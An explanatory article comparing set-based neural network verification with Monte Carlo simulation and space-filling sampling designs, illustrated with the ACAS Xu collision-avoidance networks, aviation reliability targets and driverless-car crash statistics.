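# Set-based neural network verification compared with Monte Carlo sampling and design of experiments

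## The systems, the safety question and the kinds of answer

A neural network controller is a program that reads measurements from a machine, such as an aircraft or a car, and returns a command. Its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to examples. An engineer can learn almost nothing about what the program will do in a particular situation by reading the weights. Somebody still has to judge whether it is safe to use, working from the controller and some description of the situations it will meet, in limited computing time.

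The assessor can use the budget to test single situations or to check whole sets of them at once. Testing a single situation means running the controller on it and noting whether anything went wrong. Monte Carlo simulation draws these situations independently at random, while design of experiments chooses them according to a structured plan, so that a few runs can separate the effects of several factors. Set-based verification takes a whole set, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is between one and two miles ahead, computes a region that contains every outcome those encounters can produce, and checks whether the region includes any dangerous outcomes.

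Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues wrote in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that Monte Carlo sampling and design of experiments are less comprehensive than working with sets. In one sense they are right, since a range of situations contains infinitely many points and a million runs test only a million of them. But their proofs covered ten chosen encounters, with some uncertainty around each, and they did not claim to cover the rest. An assessor may therefore have to weigh a complete answer about a small region against scattered evidence about a much larger one. Ranking the methods by comprehensiveness also tends to hide that they answer different questions.

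### A very small network

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a function to the total. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max(0, total), so a positive total stays the same and a negative one becomes zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call these two cases active and inactive. As long as no unit switches between them, the whole network is one linear formula. Its graph therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

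Take a network with a single input x, anywhere from 0 to 10, and three units:

f(x) = 100·max(0, x − 3.46) − 200·max(0, x − 3.47) + 100·max(0, x − 3.48)

Below 3.46 all three units are inactive and the output is zero. At 3.46 one unit switches on and the output rises, reaching 1 at 3.47. There a second unit with twice the weight switches on and brings the output back down to zero at 3.48, where the third unit switches on and holds it at zero. The graph is flat except for one thin spike. Suppose that any output above 0.5 is a dangerous command. Only inputs between 3.465 and 3.475 produce one, so an engineer who tests every tenth from 0 to 10 gets zero at all 101 points. This network is contrived, but nobody chooses where the units of a trained network switch on.

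### The machine around the network

Each command from the network changes the machine's position, which changes the next measurement. The network and the physical system it controls therefore form a closed loop, and a closed-loop analysis covers both together over time. An open-loop analysis covers only one execution of the network, from measurements to command.

The state space is the set of all combinations of values that the variables describing the system and its surroundings can take. For two aircraft at the same height, these variables are the positions, headings and speeds of both. A safety property is a statement that a system starting from any state in a given set never reaches a given unsafe set. A person has to specify both sets. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of proof methods for learned robot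 controllers, puts this step before any other because "behaving as desired" is ambiguous until someone has done it. In collision avoidance, the unsafe set is usually the set of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from the starting set. The property holds exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set share no points.

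### Whether failures exist, and how often they happen

An assessor can ask whether any situation in a set leads to a failure (the existence question) or how often failures occur (the frequency question). The frequency question only makes sense with an operating distribution, which describes how likely situations are to occur in real use. Its answer is a failure probability, the chance that a situation drawn from this distribution leads to a failure.

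For the spiked network, the answer depends on the question asked and the inputs considered. Some inputs from 0 to 10 produce a dangerous command. They occupy a slice 0.01 wide, so if all inputs in the range are equally likely, the network fails one time in a thousand. In a device whose inputs are spread evenly between 3.4 and 3.5, the same network fails one time in ten. No input from 4 to 10 produces a dangerous command, but that result doesn't cover any of the device's inputs.

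The two answers constrain each other a little. If no failure exists in a set, the failure probability is zero for every distribution that stays inside the set. However, a tiny failure probability is compatible with any number of failing situations. A single known failure proves that failures exist but gives almost no information about how often they occur.

### What a method can return

| Verdict | What comes with it | What the assessor may conclude |
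|---|---|---|
| Holds | a proof covering the whole set | no situation in the set leads to a failure |
| Violated | a counterexample: one concrete input or starting state that breaks the property | at least one failure exists |
| Unknown | nothing, often because time ran out | neither of the above |
| Estimate | a failure rate with an interval around it | roughly how often failures occur, under the distribution used |

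An answer in the "holds" row is only as reliable as the method that produced it. A method is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Many useful tools are sound but not complete, and some are neither.

The scoring rule in the yearly contest for such tools reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to prove it by supplying a counterexample that the organisers could run through the network. No equally quick check exists for a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

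SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, evaluates a network at many evenly spread points, then searches around the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it answers "holds", and its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the spiked network, this search could easily find only zeros. SuperSimple, another 2026 entrant, looks for a counterexample, then makes one fairly quick attempt at a proof. If the attempt fails, it answers "unknown", which by design happens often.

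A proof attempt can fail even when the property is true, usually because of over-approximation. Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation, so most tools compute a larger set that certainly contains the exact one. If the larger set avoids the unsafe set, so does the exact one, and the verdict is sound. If the larger set overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may consist entirely of outcomes that never happen.

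The small network has this problem on inputs from 4 to 10, where its output is exactly zero. A crude method might bound each of the three terms separately and add the bounds. The terms run from 54 to 654, from −1,306 to −106, and from 52 to 652, so the sum lies between −1,200 and 1,200. This range is correct but useless, because it includes values above 0.5. The method ignores that all three terms depend on the same x. Real tools recover much of the lost precision by tracking such dependencies and splitting the set into smaller pieces.

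Falsification searches for a counterexample without attempting a proof, so it can either return "violated" or fail to find one. Manganaris and colleagues therefore class it among the methods with weaker guarantees. Monte Carlo simulation returns an estimate with an interval whose width depends on the number of runs.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a good test case for this comparison because researchers have examined it with both simulation and set-based methods. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. Its five advisories are clear of conflict (carry on), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second).

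Seven variables determine the advice. Five describe the encounter in the horizontal plane: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the system's own aircraft (the ownship), and the speeds of both. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. Including the previous advisory discourages the system from changing its advice every second.

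The designers first stored the advice in a table. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to score each possible action in each state. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where neighbouring scores barely differ left 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers in a little over 2 gigabytes. That was still too much for the older certified computers on aircraft. Julian and his colleagues estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

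So they trained a network to imitate the table. A single large one needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to compute an advisory. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Only one of them has to run for any given state. In the version that verification researchers adopted, each network reads the remaining five variables, has six layers of 50 ReLU units, and outputs five scores, of which the lowest marks the preferred advisory. (The small networks in Julian and colleagues' own paper have 45 units per layer.)

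Replacing the table with a network changed the checking problem. The table has a finite number of entries and uses the nearest one for any point in between. A network computes an output at every point of a continuous space, so even if it matched the table at all 120 million grid points, its output could still spike between two of them.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties for these networks. One requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Checking the properties produced every kind of answer a proof method can give. Some properties held, one had a counterexample that matched a flaw already seen in simulation, and the check of another ran out of time. The ten properties became a standard test, and the 2026 competition still used them, split into 186 problems.

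Passing all ten would not show that the aircraft stay apart. Separation is a property of the closed loop, in which the ownship turns, the geometry changes and the latest advisory selects the next network, repeatedly for a minute or more until the intruder has gone by. A sequence of advisories that each look sensible can still bring the aircraft too close together.

Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. With their final set of 45 networks, about 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, compared with 1.47 for the table they replaced. The networks were therefore at least as good as the table on the frequency of near mid-air collisions, but Julian and colleagues cautioned that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

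Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether any failing encounter exists for the closed loop with the 50-unit networks. They assumed perfect sensors, advisories followed exactly and immediately, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which make the system's task easier. Their program searched backwards from collisions and usually found a failing encounter within a minute. The failures recurred when they replayed them on the original networks. In one, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system orders a turn back into it.

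Neither random noise nor a pilot's delay can explain that case. A good collision rate does not rule it out, because the rate compares total collisions with and without the system, and a system that prevents many collisions may still cause a few. The case gives no indication of how often it would arise. Many of the failures Bak and Tran found involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder, and whether that pairing matters depends on which other aircraft are in the airspace.

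### One in a billion

Under the US rule for large transport airplanes, as published in the Federal Register (2024), each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. The improbability requirement concerns frequency, for which civil aviation has a numerical limit. The ban on single failures is closer to an existence question, because one single failure that causes a catastrophic condition is enough to violate it.

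The rule defines "extremely improbable" in words, as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a figure: an average probability of roughly one in a billion or less per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes flying 3,000 hours a year each would take about 333 years to reach a billion hours. The circular adds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show compliance, because the assumptions and data behind it are uncertain.

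ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, so the figure serves here as a reference point, not a legal test. An assessor also can't compare 1.45 in 10,000 with it directly, because 1.45 in 10,000 is a rate per encounter, the guideline is a rate per flight hour, and most near mid-air collisions are not collisions. To use made-up figures, if one near mid-air collision in ten became an actual collision and an aircraft met such an encounter every 1,000 hours, there would be about 1.5 collisions per 100 million flight hours, some fifteen times the guideline. With an encounter every 100,000 hours, the rate would be about one-seventh of the guideline. The networks are the same in both cases, so the assessor needs air traffic data to know which one applies.

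## Monte Carlo simulation: what runs without a failure prove

In a Monte Carlo assessment, an engineer first specifies a probability distribution over situations, such as the distances, headings and speeds of two aircraft. A computer draws a situation at random from this distribution, simulates the controller and the machine together until the situation is over, and records whether the system entered the unsafe set. It does this for n independent draws and estimates the failure probability p as k/n, where k is the number of failures.

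That takes one division. It is harder to say how far k/n can be from p, especially when k is zero.

### Runs without a failure

Each run fails with probability p and passes with probability 1 − p. Because the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the spiked network, p is 0.001 when all inputs from 0 to 10 are equally likely, so an engineer who tests 101 random inputs has a 10% chance of hitting the spike. The chance is 63% with 1,000 inputs and 95% with 3,000.

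After n clean runs, an assessor can use the formula to find the values of p that would make that result surprising, conventionally taken to mean less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n.

After 1.5 million runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 2 in a million at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a billion, the figure used in aviation, takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, or about 4.6 billion at 99% confidence.

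The confidence level describes the procedure. If p were above 2 in a million, 1.5 million runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed about the system beforehand. A system that fails once in a million runs on average has a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million runs without a failure, so a clean record does not distinguish it from a system that never fails.

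In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) preferred to include the prior belief explicitly. They modelled an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run without failing for a time t. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for another t without failing is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours and an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires either a billion hours of observation without a failure or a strong, justified prior belief that the program is reliable.

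The bound also applies only to the exact system that the engineer tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time again. This matters a lot for neural networks because retraining changes all the weights at once. When Julian and colleagues deleted connections from their large collision-avoidance network and retrained the rest, the network's advice changed in scattered places across the input space. A test record without failures from before retraining therefore provides little evidence about the retrained network.

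### When some runs fail

If some runs fail, the assessor needs an interval around k/n. The probability of exactly k failures in n runs is the binomial formula

P(k) = n! / (k!·(n − k)!) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses this formula directly. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the value at which k or more would. The interval contains the true p in at least 95% of repeated assessments, whatever p is.

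Suppose 3,000 random tests of the spiked network produce three failures. The estimate is 0.001, which happens to be right, and the interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0029. The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a lower end below zero because it relies on a normal approximation that breaks down when there are few failures.

With zero failures, the two-sided interval has an upper end of 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction. An assessor who only cares whether p is too high can put all 5% on the upper side. Each failure then raises the bound, and with it the number of runs needed to support a given claim:

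| Failures seen | Upper bound on p (95%, one-sided) | Runs needed to show p is below one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 billion |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 billion |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 billion |

Measuring a rate takes many more runs than bounding it. The standard error of k/n is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. A later section describes methods that can reduce this number by steering the runs towards failures.

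### More variables, same error

Neither the 3/n bound nor the relative error depends on the number of variables. A grid with ten values per variable needs 10 million runs for seven variables and a trillion for twelve, while 1.5 million random runs without a failure give a bound of 2 in a million for either number of variables. The number of layers in the network doesn't matter either, because the method uses only whether each run failed. This is the main reason engineers use Monte Carlo simulation on systems too complicated for other methods.

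Extra variables can still make failures harder to find, because they can make p smaller. Suppose a failure occurs only when each of five independent, uniformly distributed variables falls in one particular tenth of its range. Then p is one in 100,000, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 300,000 runs. With ten such variables, it takes about 30 billion. Each new variable also needs an accurate probability distribution.

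### Which distribution

The estimate k/n and the bound 3/n both apply to the distribution that the simulation sampled from. An engineer without traffic data may choose a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely. This is as specific an assumption as any other, even if it looks neutral, and it doesn't match real air traffic.

Take a collision avoidance system that fails only when its own aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast, the pairing that turned up in many of the failures Bak and Tran found. The speeds in their analysis run from 100 to 1,200 ft per second for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Say that "slow" means the bottom tenth of the first range, "fast" means the top tenth of the second, and one in 500 such encounters ends in a failure. The failure rate and the traffic shares below are made up:

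| Encounters drawn from | Share that are slow-fast | Failure probability | Failures expected in 1.5 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform speeds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 30 |
| Airspace with almost no such traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 million | 0.03 |
| Airspace shared by slow drones and fast jets | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,500 | 600 |

An assessor who samples from the quiet airspace will almost certainly see no failures in 1.5 million runs and will correctly report that p is below 2 in a million for that airspace. In the third row, the true figure for the same system is 200 times higher than that bound. Uniform sampling gives the wrong rate for both airspaces, but it reveals that the failures exist.

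Julian and colleagues found that their large network preferred a different advisory from the original table at 2.02% of the 120 million grid points. This percentage counts every point equally, so it is in effect a uniform measure. It doesn't show whether the disagreements lie where aircraft actually fly or whether they lead to worse outcomes. In simulated encounters, the network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table.

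### A billion hours of testing

In the early 1990s, several researchers used this arithmetic to argue that nobody could demonstrate the reliability that regulators wanted from flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

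They also looked at whether finding and fixing bugs could reduce the time required. In data from one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell steadily with each bug removed. They extended the trend and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, because these can be tested faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that gets ten inputs a second, like a flight controller, needs over a million years of testing. One that gets a single input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that gets an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this exception had little practical value, since such systems usually aren't the real-time systems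 they were writing about.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same argument to self-driving cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries, though they thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries if the cars were nearly perfect.

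### What has happened since

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates of billions of miles from RAND (Kalra and Paddock's institution), Mobileye and Volvo all relied on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposed a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. They also limited the bell curve to cases with more than 30 expected failures.

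Computers have also become much faster, and in a follow-up essay, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges each run can tell a failure from a success. They also complained that other authors had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had only calculated how much failure-free operation each claim needs, so that readers could decide whether that much testing was practical.

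Waymo's taxis have now driven roughly 275 million miles without a human driver, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. They had covered more than 270 million by the end of June 2026, including about 50 million in the previous three months, so they should have passed 275 million in July.

However, the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its published comparison also leaves out freeways, while the national death rate includes them. The required distance also depends on the national rate, which changes over time. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate of fatal crashes has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million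 miles since 2014. At 1.34, its figure for 2022, the required distance without a fatal crash would be 224 million miles.

For less extreme outcomes, the evidence is already strong, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had 47 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 94% reduction from about 50 crashes to about 3. Three events give an imprecise estimate, but the exact interval around 3 reaches only 8.8. Researchers can therefore detect a large difference from the benchmark long before they can measure the rate precisely.

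In its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of US car insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Some unnamed critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent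 cars with modern driver assistance, so newer technology in the human-driven cars accounts for very little of the gap.

The distribution matters here, as it did for the aircraft. Waymo's cars have 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.91 in Los Angeles, while human drivers have 7.25 and 2.42. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles, and most of that difference comes from the human crash rates. Waymo also reweights its benchmarks by neighbourhood, because its taxis spend more time in some parts of a city than others.

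All of this evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers, while Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. Sampling also works well before release if the system crashes often enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track, and found about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. At that rate, 33,000 miles are enough to produce about 100 crashes and a relative error of 10%, but a safer system would need more miles to reach the same precision.

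### Simulated encounters

Collision avoidance comes close to Butler and Finelli's exception, because aircraft rarely meet at close range and a computer can simulate each encounter quickly. If an encounter happens every 1,000 flight hours, a limit of one failure per billion hours becomes one failure per million encounters, and 3 million simulated encounters without a failure would support it. Even 3 billion are feasible. Based on Julian and colleagues' timings, the 45 small ACAS Xu networks need about 0.012 milliseconds per evaluation on a modern computer. An 80-second encounter with one advisory per second then takes about a millisecond of network time. Three billion encounters would take a single processor about a month, plus the time needed to simulate the flying.

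An evaluation of this kind needs an encounter model, a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft can approach each other. Julian and colleagues first simulated 1.5 million encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the large network, or about 232 near mid-air collisions against 191 if every encounter counts equally. The exact intervals, 1.35 to 1.76 and 1.10 to 1.47 per 10,000, overlap, so the evidence for the network's advantage is suggestive at best.

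They ran the 10 million encounters later, after changing the table so that it no longer interrupted its own alerts. The table had 1.47 collisions per 10,000 encounters, and the first set of small networks had 1.85. That is about 370 more collisions, where chance would typically account for about 60, so the simulation detected a real deterioration. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.56 and then to 1.45. The remaining difference from the table is about 21 collisions, well within chance. The data support the conclusion that the final networks are about as safe as the table on these encounters, but not that they are safer.

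A rate such as 1.45 in 10,000 depends heavily on how dangerous the simulated encounters are. Evaluators therefore often divide it by the rate for the same encounters flown without any collision avoidance system, which gives the risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and smaller is better. Julian and colleagues compared their networks with the table instead, so the baseline in this example is invented. If 30 in 10,000 of their encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision without any system, the networks' risk ratio would be about 0.05.

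The ratio does not depend on how many harmless encounters the encounter model includes. If an engineer adds a million encounters in which the aircraft would pass miles apart, both rates fall by the same factor. The ratio still depends on the mix of dangerous encounters. If the system handles head-on approaches well and slow-fast pairs badly, the ratio changes with the proportion of each.

A ratio of 0.05 can also arise in different ways. The system might fail to prevent 5% of the collisions and cause none, or it might fail to prevent 3% and cause new ones equal to another 2%. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by simulating each encounter with and without the system and counting the collisions that happen only with it.

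## Latin hypercube and Sobol sampling: spreading the runs evenly

Independent random draws crowd some regions and leave others empty, and drawing more points does not necessarily fill the gaps (*Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*, 2015). Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention Latin hypercube sampling as a remedy because it covers the state space evenly with fewer runs. Covering the space evenly often lets an engineer estimate an average from far fewer runs, but it hardly helps find a small region of failures.

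### Building a Latin hypercube sample

The method came from nuclear reactor safety, where a single run of a simulation could take hours on the fastest computers of the 1970s. McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a reprint of the 1979 paper that introduced the method, choose n runs as follows:

1. Cut the range of each variable into n slices of equal probability. If all values are equally likely, the slices have equal width.
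2. Draw one value at random inside each slice. Each variable now has a list of n values.
3. Shuffle each list separately.
4. Read across the lists. The first value from every list makes up the first run, the second values make up the second run, and so on.

Take the two speeds from the collision-avoidance example, with five runs. The ownship's range, 100 to 1,200 ft per second, gives slices 220 wide, and the intruder's range, 0 to 1,200, gives slices 240 wide. One possible sample, listed by ownship speed, is:

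| Ownship slice | Ownship speed | Intruder slice | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 3 | 610 |
| 2 | 480 | 5 | 1,010 |
| 3 | 590 | 1 | 130 |
| 4 | 900 | 4 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,150 | 2 | 300 |

Each slice appears exactly once in each column, but the sample has runs in only five of the 25 cells that the two sets of slices form. None of these runs pairs the slowest ownship slice with the fastest intruder slice, and only one in five such samples would include that pair.

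The shuffle can also line up two variables by chance. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) shows a five-run sample in three variables in which two of the variables lie roughly along a diagonal, so most combinations of those two go untested. One remedy is to search for the Latin hypercube whose two closest points are as far apart as possible. Another is to start from an orthogonal array, a table that balances pairs of variables as well as single ones. *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration* (Boschini and Gerosa, 2026) gives a construction for any prime number q. It uses q² runs, handles up to q + 1 variables, and puts exactly one run in each cell of a q-by-q grid for every pair of variables. With q = 11, the design covers up to 12 variables in 121 runs, and one of those runs is certain to pair an ownship from the slowest eleventh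 of its range with an intruder from the fastest eleventh.

### Sobol sequences

An engineer has to choose the size of a Latin hypercube sample in advance, because adding a run later generally makes the sample uneven. A Sobol sequence is an endless list of points in a fixed order, in which later points fill the gaps that earlier ones left, so an engineer can stop, look at the results and continue from the same place.

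For one variable scaled from 0 to 1, Sobol points come from writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary and reversing their digits after the binary point. The number 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. The number 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 1/4. The next five points are 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8.

If every variable used this same list, all the points would lie on a diagonal. Sobol's construction therefore multiplies the binary digits by a different fixed table of zeros and ones for each variable. In two variables, the first four points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), which puts one point in each quarter of each variable's range and one in each quadrant of the square. A four-run Latin hypercube guarantees only one point in each quarter of each range, and one in three such designs leaves two quadrants empty. The first 16 Sobol points put one point in each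 of 16 equal boxes, whether the engineer cuts the square 16 by 1, 8 by 2, 4 by 4, 2 by 8 or 1 by 16. This balance is exact only when the number of points is a power of two, so 1,024 runs are a better choice than 1,000. Achieving it also takes more points as the number of variables grows.

Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random points with fixed, evenly spread ones. Its main practical drawback is that the results do not show how accurate the average is. *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo* (Owen, 1998) addresses this by scrambling the points' digits at random, in a way that keeps the points evenly spread, and repeating the calculation with several independent scramblings. The variation among the resulting averages gives an estimate of the error.

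### Estimating an average

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the average of some response, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft during an encounter. If the response has variance σ², the average of n independent runs has variance σ²/n. How much a Latin hypercube reduces this variance depends on the shape of the response.

Any response splits into a constant, a part for each variable alone, and interactions, which depend on two or more variables together. Owen's example, with two variables between 0 and 1, is

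30 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ − 16x₁x₂ = 41 + 12(x₁ − ½) + 2(x₂ − ½) − 16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The constant, 41, is the average. The next two terms each depend on one variable and make up the additive part, and the last term is the interaction. If all inputs are equally likely, the variances of these three terms are 12, 0.33 and 1.78, which add up to 14.11.

Stein (1987), in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, showed that for large n the variance of a Latin hypercube average is

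(1/n) · (σ² − the variance of the additive part)

The additive part drops out because each variable's values are spread almost perfectly over its range, so the high and low values cancel. In Owen's example, only the interaction's variance of 1.78 remains out of a total of 14.11, so a Latin hypercube needs about one-eighth as many runs as independent sampling for the same precision.

McKay and his colleagues saw an even larger gain in a simulation of a water-filled pipe bursting, with four uncertain inputs and 16 runs per sample. Over 50 repetitions, the Latin hypercube estimates of average pressure had about a quarter of the standard deviation of the independent ones. Independent sampling would have needed roughly 256 runs to match that. McKay's team also proved that a Latin hypercube is never worse than independent sampling when the response only rises, or only falls, with each input.

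Without that condition, a Latin hypercube can be worse than independent sampling. Owen proved in 1997 that, for any response with finite variance σ², the variance of the estimate from n runs is at most σ²/(n − 1), the same as from n − 1 independent runs. With 1,000 runs, the variance is therefore at most about 0.1% higher than with independent sampling. The variance can equal this bound. Suppose that a system fails when two variables are both in the lower half of their ranges or both in the upper half, which happens half the time. A Latin hypercube with two runs puts either both runs in the failing quadrants or neither, so the estimated failure rate is always 0 or 1. The variance of this estimate is 1/4, compared with 1/8 for two independent runs.

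Sobol points can also balance out interactions between a few variables, so they often do even better. Their record in high dimensions is mixed. Owen cites one set of tests in which the advantage over random sampling usually disappeared by about eight variables, and another in which quasi-Monte Carlo worked very well on some financial problems with 360 variables. One such problem was almost entirely additive, which makes it much easier than the number of variables suggests.

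### Small failure regions

A failure probability is also an average, of a response that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it passes. Stein's formula applies to it, but the additive part is usually tiny. Suppose that five variables all run from 0 to 1 and that failures fill a cube with sides of 0.1, so that the failure probability p is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If we know only that the first variable is in the tenth of its range where failures occur, the chance of failure is still only one in 10,000. A Latin hypercube removes only the additive part, which here is 0.045% of the variance, so the engineer needs almost as many runs as with independent sampling.

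Boschini and Gerosa ran into the same problem in astronomy. They estimated the fraction of black-hole mergers that gravitational-wave detectors would pick up. The response depends on 15 variables and switches quite sharply from "missed" to "detected". Only 1.7% of its variance was additive, and 85.9% came from interactions among three or more variables. With 994,009 simulated signals per estimate, the variance of the Latin hypercube estimate was 0.96 times that of independent sampling. With 200 repetitions, they could detect only reductions of more than about 20%, so this difference is indistinguishable from chance.

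The chance that a Latin hypercube sample of n points finds a failure region of probability p is at most n·p. Although the points are not independent, each one taken on its own is uniformly distributed over the whole space, as Drew and Homem-de-Mello (2005) note in *Some Large Deviations Results for Latin Hypercube Sampling*. Each point therefore lands in the failure region with probability p, and the chance that at least one does cannot exceed the sum of these n probabilities. The same limit applies to scrambled Sobol points, since each of these is also uniform on its own.

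With 1,000 points, the chance of hitting the cube with sides of 0.1 is at most 1,000/100,000, or 1%. Independent points already have a 0.995% chance, by the detection formula from the previous section, so spreading the points evenly can add at most 0.005 percentage points.

A Latin hypercube is more likely than independent sampling to find a failure region that depends on a single variable. Suppose the system fails whenever one variable lies in a particular interval of width 0.01, whatever the values of the others. A Latin hypercube with 200 points cuts that variable into slices of width 0.005 and puts a point in each. Any interval of width 0.01 contains at least one whole slice, so the sample is certain to find a failure. Independent sampling with 200 points finds one 87% of the time. Both results hold for any number of other variables.

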